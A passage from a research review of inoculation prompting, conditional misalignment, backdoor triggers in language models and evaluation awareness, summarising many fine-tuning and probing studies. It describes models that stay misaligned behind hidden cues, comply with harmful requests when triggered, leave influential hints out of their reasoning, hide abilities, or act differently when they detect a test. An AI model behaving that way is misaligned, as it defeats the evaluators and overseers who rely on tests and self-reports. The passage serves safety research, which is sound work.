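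These are the results we would expect from a switch, except that irrelevant sentences made both habits carry over more strongly in the test with Spanish and capitals. Each condition had only one training run, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Paraphrases might also weaken suppression because some of them elicit the behaviour less effectively than the original, which would fit the first account.

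### Inside an inoculated model

A model that gives a clean reply may never have learned the misalignment, or may have learned to show it only when a trigger is present. To distinguish these cases, another 2026 experiment, on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, measured the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The experiment fine-tuned several copies on bad medical advice and found a direction along which a misaligned copy's activations differed from the original model's. Removing this direction cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, so the direction helps cause them.

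On questions unrelated to medicine, the copy trained without a system prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time. Training with the "malicious, evil" prompt reduced this to 3.6%, about the same as for the original model. Training with irrelevant facts, such as Iceland having no mosquitoes, reduced it to 14.3%. A prompt's meaning made no measurable difference to the internal change after allowing for how much the prompt suppressed the behaviour. Putting the training prompts back moved the activations of all the inoculated copies a good part of the way back towards those of the misaligned copy, so most of the apparent removal was suppression.

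With its training prompt restored, the copy inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time on a standard set of eight questions. The original model, which had no harmful training, gave them 39.7% of the time under the same prompt, so the copy's replies are not evidence of hidden misalignment. The copy trained with irrelevant facts gave misaligned answers 22.6% of the time when its prompt was restored, compared with 0.2% for the original model, so its training must have created the trigger.

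This second trigger was also much broader than intended. Five factual statements absent from training, on subjects such as pianos and the Sahara, each produced misaligned answers 17% to 25% of the time, as did the claim that Iceland has many mosquitoes. An instruction to use complete sentences had almost no effect. The model may have learned to respond to any statement of fact, but testing one instruction is not enough to establish this. The "evil" copy did not respond to the two unseen facts tried on it or to a prompt with the opposite meaning. A meaningful prompt may therefore leave a narrower trigger than a meaningless one, even if the model has learned much the same thing internally.

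### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same problem with other ways of preventing emergent misalignment. Conditional misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. They asked eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the coherent answers that an AI judge rated as badly misaligned. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data.

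| Intervention | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
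| Training requests that give an educational reason for insecure code | GPT-4o | Classroom setting | Near 0% | 0.3% |
| Training requests that give an educational reason for insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Classroom setting | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless data worked worst. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, both models showed almost no problems on the standard questions, so a developer who relied on those questions would have no warning. The harmless chats presumably taught the models to behave normally outside code, but nothing about code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

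Later training on harmless chats worked much better. The remaining rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of at most 2,400 from three training runs, so it is weak evidence of a lasting problem.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison and the rest were safe. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. No fixed string connects the fish recipes with that question, so the model must have linked them by subject.

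### Prompts with the opposite meaning

Surprising prompts can bring misalignment back after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt. The model behaved well with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt called it truthful or truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back.

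The clearest comparison uses the Hitler persona described earlier, which appears only when the user asks for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated new copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona almost disappeared when these copies had no system prompt, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, so the model was apparently responding to the instruction's words rather than their meaning.

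Another prompt in this test, "When roleplaying, be funny!", produced the persona in 0% to 90% of replies, depending on the training run. But it also raised the rate to 69% in models without inoculation, so inoculation may not be the cause.

A different inoculation instruction gave the opposite result. It told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The persona then returned in 90% of replies with the exact instruction, and also with some paraphrases that kept the meaning but used quite different words. It did not return when the researchers changed the meaning by deleting just "well-known" or "20th-century".

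Both results come from GPT-4.1 with the same data about the persona, so the model's capability alone doesn't determine whether a trigger works by meaning or by wording. How specific the instruction is may also matter, since "a well-known 20th-century person" describes Hitler more closely than "an unexpected character" does, but two instructions are too few to tell.

### The source of the training replies

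Inoculation left less conditional misalignment when a model trained on its own replies, though the difference was only slight for one of the three models. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on false answers to trivia questions, using the instruction to answer falsely as the inoculation prompt. They then restored that instruction while asking the eight general questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's false answers and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, with a longer instruction, the rates were 18.4% and 2.1%. For Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, they were 16.1% and 15.1%.

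Despite the Qwen result, the source of the replies does seem to matter for that model. When stricter filtering made the other model's replies less like Qwen's own, the gap grew to 11.5% against 2.3%. The researchers also ranked replies by their probability under the model. Conditional misalignment mostly rose as the replies became less probable, in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. This fits the idea that improbable data change a model more.

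Training on written-out reasoning also helped DeepSeek-V3.1. Its rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers kept only the answers. Training with the reasoning did not help Qwen3.

These details matter for deployed models because Anthropic uses inoculation in training Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production setting, where the model learned from its own replies and reasoned before answering. However, they tested the model without the training prompt, so the figure does not measure how much misalignment would return if the prompt were present.

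### Showing the model where the trigger ends

If every training example has the same prompt, the trigger could be that exact sentence, anything with the same meaning, or any similar wording, and the data fit each of these equally well. Which one the model learns depends on its earlier training, much as with the inductive backdoors discussed above.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues reduced this ambiguity with what they call stratified inoculation. Examples with the unwanted habit keep the fixed inoculation prompt, while examples clearly free of it get various other prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. In a dataset of French answers, for instance, the answers in capitals would come with an instruction to use capitals, and the few in ordinary letters would come with other prompts, some telling the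 model not to use capitals.

Across five pairs of wanted and unwanted habits, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted habit, this method reduced it to about the level of a model trained only on clean examples. It also preserved more of the wanted habit. Clean examples made up 5% of the original data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. Using a single neutral prompt with the clean examples helped somewhat, but using a variety helped more, including against kinds of prompt absent from training.

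This differs from paraphrasing the inoculation prompt, which weakened suppression in the Qwen2.5 experiments. Paraphrasing pairs more prompts with the unwanted habit, whereas the varied prompts here are paired with examples that lack it. The method therefore depends on sorting the data correctly. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed contaminated examples into the clean ones, the unwanted habit spread to other prompts. Mixing clean examples into the contaminated ones did little harm. In both cases, the exact inoculation prompt still works as a trigger unless developers take further steps to weaken or block it.

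### Does reliance on meaning grow with capability?

The table lists the results that bear most directly on meaning and wording, with the models behind them.

| Result | Model | Parameters | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tag does not prevent emergent misalignment | GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | Meaning |
| "You are Alice" works only after the model learns her language | Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | Existing associations |
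| Hating owls works as inoculation, loving birds does not | GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | Wording |
| Irrelevant facts partly prevent emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | Arbitrary switch |
| The opposite instruction brings back the Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | Wording |
| Paraphrases bring it back, but near-copies with words missing do not | GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | Meaning |

Some GPT-4.1 results suggest that the prompt's meaning matters and others suggest that it doesn't, while even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 shows an effect of learned associations. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that capable models need a meaningful prompt and small ones respond to anything, though the first and fourth rows alone might suggest it.

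Differences between models in the rate of conditional misalignment also don't show whether a model reads the trigger's meaning. In the test that ranked replies by probability, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 685 billion parameters, had lower rates than Qwen3, with 32 billion (0.2% against 2.7% for the most probable replies). But with bad security advice under an educational pretext, GPT-4.1 reached 11.6% and Qwen3 only 3.3%. These models come from different developers, and a high rate shows only that the trigger has a strong effect, which is possible without the model understanding it.

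None of these studies varies size while holding the rest fixed. To do so, a researcher would take several sizes from one model family and train each to answer in capitals when the system prompt contains a sentence such as "The user lives in Madrid". This sentence has a meaning but does not ask for capitals, so it avoids the problem with the "evil" prompt, which changes even an untrained model. She would then measure how often capitals appear with

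- the exact sentence (E),
- a paraphrase with few words in common, such as "This person's home is in the Spanish capital" (P),
- a sentence with similar wording and a different meaning, such as "The user never lived in Madrid" (L).

The ratio P/E measures reliance on the trigger's meaning, and L/E measures reliance on its wording. Suppose that E is 90% in both a small and a large model. If P is 9% and L is 81% in the small model, its P/E is 0.1 and its L/E is 0.9. If P is 72% and L is 18% in the large model, its P/E is 0.8 and its L/E is 0.2.

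A low P/E in the small model could mean that it cannot recognise the paraphrase, or that it can recognise it but learned the wording instead because nothing in the data discouraged this. To tell these apart, she could repeat the training with contrasting examples, as in stratified inoculation, so that only the meaning predicts the capitals. If the small model then responded to new paraphrases, it had been able to use the meaning all along. She would also need many training runs at each size. Given the range from 0% to 90% in the Hitler experiment, a standard deviation of 35 percentage points between runs is plausible. With that much variation, it takes about 12 runs to bring the standard error down to 10 points.

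## Reasoning models that describe triggers and recognise tests

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. If the model has a backdoor, the planted behaviour might appear in the reasoning, the answer or both, and the reasoning might or might not mention the trigger. If more capable models reason about their triggers, their backdoors could work differently from those of small models that answer immediately.

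### A planted detour that rarely reaches the answer

In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its reasoning on certain maths problems drifted to a different problem. The trigger was the problem itself, however the user worded it. They poisoned only the reasoning in the training examples and left the final answers correct.

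On 400 test questions, the most heavily poisoned model ended 63.75% of its chains of thought on the wrong problem, but only 14% of its final answers were for the wrong problem. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes models more robust to backdoors, partly because a model can detect the mismatch and correct itself.

This explains little of the gap, because the model explicitly discussed the mismatch in only 17 of 680 samples. Much more often, it wrote out the detour and then answered the original question as if the detour were not there. The training examples had shown this combination, so the model may have learned to disregard the detour, as the researchers acknowledge. When they also made the training answers to one problem wrong, 84% of the model's answers to that problem were wrong. So the result does not show that reasoning protects a model against backdoors in general.

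A cue can also change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Foerster and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and others, who put problematic hints in prompts. When the hints influenced the models, the chain of thought omitted them 59% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81% for DeepSeek-R1. A chain of thought that never mentions a trigger is therefore weak evidence that the trigger had no effect.

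Reasoning in the training data is a separate matter, and its effects were inconsistent in the removal and inoculation experiments described earlier.

### Asking a model for its own trigger

Another approach is to ask a backdoored model what triggers its backdoor. Betley, Bao and others found in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their own behaviour without being trained to. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of that paper's experiments on models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. In one, they trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to choose risky gambles, then asked whether it preferred risk or safety. All its answers correctly described its preference for risk.

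Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations had the same effect as the fine-tuning. This suggests why a backdoor might be harder for a model to report. A preference for risk shifts the activations on every prompt, including the question about the preference. A model that switches to German after "marigold" may have ordinary activations when someone asks about its behaviour, because the question doesn't contain that word. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-description got worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

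Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested whether models can name the trigger. They planted one backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and another in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. They then explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to reason about what its own trigger might be. Each guess received the score

(words shared by the guess and the trigger) / (all distinct words in either).

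If the trigger is "marigold", the guess "marigold garden" scores 1/2. Only the best of up to 200 guesses per prompt counted. This is generous, because someone who did not know the trigger could not tell which guess was best.

Both models scored 0. Yet the trigger raised the poisoned Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 14.5% to 79.4%. A model can therefore respond to a trigger most of the time without being able to name it.

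One likely reason is the reversal curse, in which models that learn "A leads to B" tend not to learn "B comes from A". In ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger appears only in the prompt, so the model is never trained to write it. Shen and colleagues added reversed examples, in which the model was given the reply and had to produce the prompt, but the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042.

According to Shen and colleagues, reversed examples had worked for Betley, Bao and others in larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They suggest that smaller models lack the necessary reasoning ability, but also point out that the earlier backdoors were simpler. The tests also differed. Betley, Bao and others showed the model a bad reply, had it write a prompt that would produce that reply, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Together, the two studies are therefore only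 weak evidence that larger models do better.

Shen and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its guess set off the backdoor. Scores then reached 0.54 to 1.00 across five backdoors, often after a sudden jump. But the model could also learn from the rewards which guesses worked, and it could make about 8,000 guesses during training, so it might have found the trigger partly by searching. A useful control would be to train a model without a backdoor to guess the poisoned model's trigger, using the same rewards. If it succeeded just as quickly, the poisoned model's guesses would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

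### Self-reports in larger models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly compared model sizes. They planted known behaviours in many copies of a model, then trained one adapter, a small set of added weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. Some copies had backdoors, such as adding errors only when the user asks for a spelling correction.

With the adapter, Qwen3 correctly described behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at all three sizes tested. Larger models therefore learned to describe their behaviours better, but were no better at it without the adapter. These rates combine backdoors with behaviours that have no trigger, so they do not measure how well the models described triggers.

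In one test, researchers trained nine versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter got seven of them to reveal this willingness at least once, but they never mentioned the cipher, which was the trigger. The researchers find this unsurprising, because the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages.

Models with an adapter can also report behaviours they don't have. In two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of replies claimed such behaviours, compared with 15.8% in similar models without that training. A single report is therefore weak evidence of a hidden behaviour.

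### Probing for signs of a test

Some cues affect models even though nobody planted them. One is any sign that a prompt comes from a test rather than an ordinary user. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. It matters for backdoors because "this is a test" is a trigger that a model has to recognise from context.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured it in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of prompt. For each layer, they averaged the activations for a set of test-like examples and for a set of deployment-like ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives the direction v. A new prompt with T tokens and activations h₁ to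 h_T then scores

s = (1/T) × (h₁·v + h₂·v + … + h_T·v).

They applied the probe to 400 other prompts with known labels and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each model, they took the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5.

That distance increased with model size, and the researchers describe the trend as a power law, distance = c × N^a, where N is the number of parameters. They draw a smoothed line but give no value for a and no measure of fit. The power law cannot hold for arbitrarily large models, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5. For example, if the distance were 0.10 at 1 billion parameters and 0.25 at 70 billion, a would be about 0.22 and the curve would reach 0.5 at about 1.7 trillion parameters.

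The evidence for a trend within model families is thin. The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and five of Gemma 3, so only Gemma 3 could show the shape of a curve. They also excluded Qwen, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected its training data had included benchmark questions.

### More sizes from each family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied nearly the same probe to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment, a question that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

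| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
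| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither family shows a steady rise. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of one AUROC is about 0.025, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the drop in Qwen from 3 to 7 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, both measures fall with size. Larger Gemma 2 models also seemed less susceptible to poisoning, but no evidence so far links the two results. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. His results refute a law for all families, but not the trend in Gemma 3, which he did not test.

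A strong probe signal also did not mean that a model could answer the question. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between probe AUROC and answer accuracy is about −0.26. The smallest Llama 3.2 model had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but answered correctly only 50.8% of the time, and 40% of its replies were unusable.

Manek also found that the best layer moved from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to earlier in the largest ones. He cautiously suggests that larger models might represent the distinction more abstractly. The result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen is evidence against this. Its signal peaked at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of its 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, so at the first layer the model had not yet combined information from different words, and the score could depend only on which tokens the prompt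 contained.

### Format or context

A probe might also respond to the layout of benchmark questions, such as four lettered options, instead of to testing itself. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. She trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. She trained another on data that also included informal test items and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

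| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the layout of the requests. Rewriting them in a formal style without changing the layout had almost no effect.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. All the informal test items were opening lines from one collection of dialogues. A single opening line may hold no sign of a test, yet the probe identified every one, so it may have learned the style of that collection. It may also have identified the rewritten requests by the style of the model that rewrote them. A researcher would have to try the probe on informal test items from a new source to rule this out.

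The objection does not necessarily apply to Chaudhary and colleagues, who built their probe from a different set of examples. But their 400 labelled prompts could still differ in format as well as in purpose. In GPT-OSS, changing only the template that marks conversation turns substantially altered the peak signal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore adds controls for such artefacts.

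In a later study, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning, to see which cues the models cited. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial-looking details such as invented names. At around 12 billion parameters, this share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose.

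This is the most direct evidence so far that larger models use different cues, but the explanations may not reflect what determined the classification. A small model might also respond to context but be unable to describe it. To check this, the researchers estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one, which fits a shift from isolated cues to wider context. However, the prompts were built around format and artificial details, so the check could not show much about other cues.

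### Newer and more capable models

Small models can separate tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six newer open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

Outside researchers cannot see the activations of most frontier models, so they have to ask the models whether a transcript looks like a test. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and others in which state-of-the-art models classified transcripts as tests or real use with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses up to 20 yes-or-no questions about each transcript and averages the answers, so a transcript that looks like a test on 15 of 20 questions scores 0.75. Three of the questions do not mention evaluation and ask, for instance, whether the conversation seems spontaneous.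 These methods measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but they do not show how often it considers the possibility unprompted, which is what would matter for a trigger.

### From recognising a cue to acting on it

If a backdoor acts only when the model recognises the trigger, then

attack success rate = r × a,

where r is the share of triggered prompts that the model recognises and a is the share of those on which it then shows the planted behaviour. Evaluation awareness concerns only r. A model that recognises 90% of tests but changes its behaviour in a tenth of those cases has an attack success rate of 9%.

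Even r may be lower than an AUROC suggests, because a useful backdoor also needs few false triggers. If the scores of both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of A and a false-trigger rate of f allow

r = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(A) + Φ⁻¹(f)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false-trigger rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.75 gives r of about 8.5%, and 0.83 gives about 16%. These are not upper limits for a deliberate backdoor, because training on the trigger can improve recognition, as the earlier experiment with code written among agents suggests.

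Size alone does not seem to determine whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reply lengths for paired prompts that differed in signs of evaluation. Length hardly changed in Qwen models with 0.6, 14 and 235 billion parameters, but fell by 22% in the 30-billion model. Other measures did show a response in the largest model. In Llama 4, replies became 55% longer. Models can also learn this behaviour through deliberate training. Devbunova describes one that Hua and others trained to act differently when it appeared to be under evaluation, which is in effect a backdoor with a test as its trigger.

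Someone who planted such a backdoor in a small model might get a misleading result in either direction. If small models rely on format, the behaviour would appear on nearly every benchmark question and when an ordinary user asks for help with a multiple-choice quiz, but rarely in a test that looks like everyday work. A larger model that relied on context could do the reverse, and comparing attack success only on standard benchmarks would not reveal the difference.
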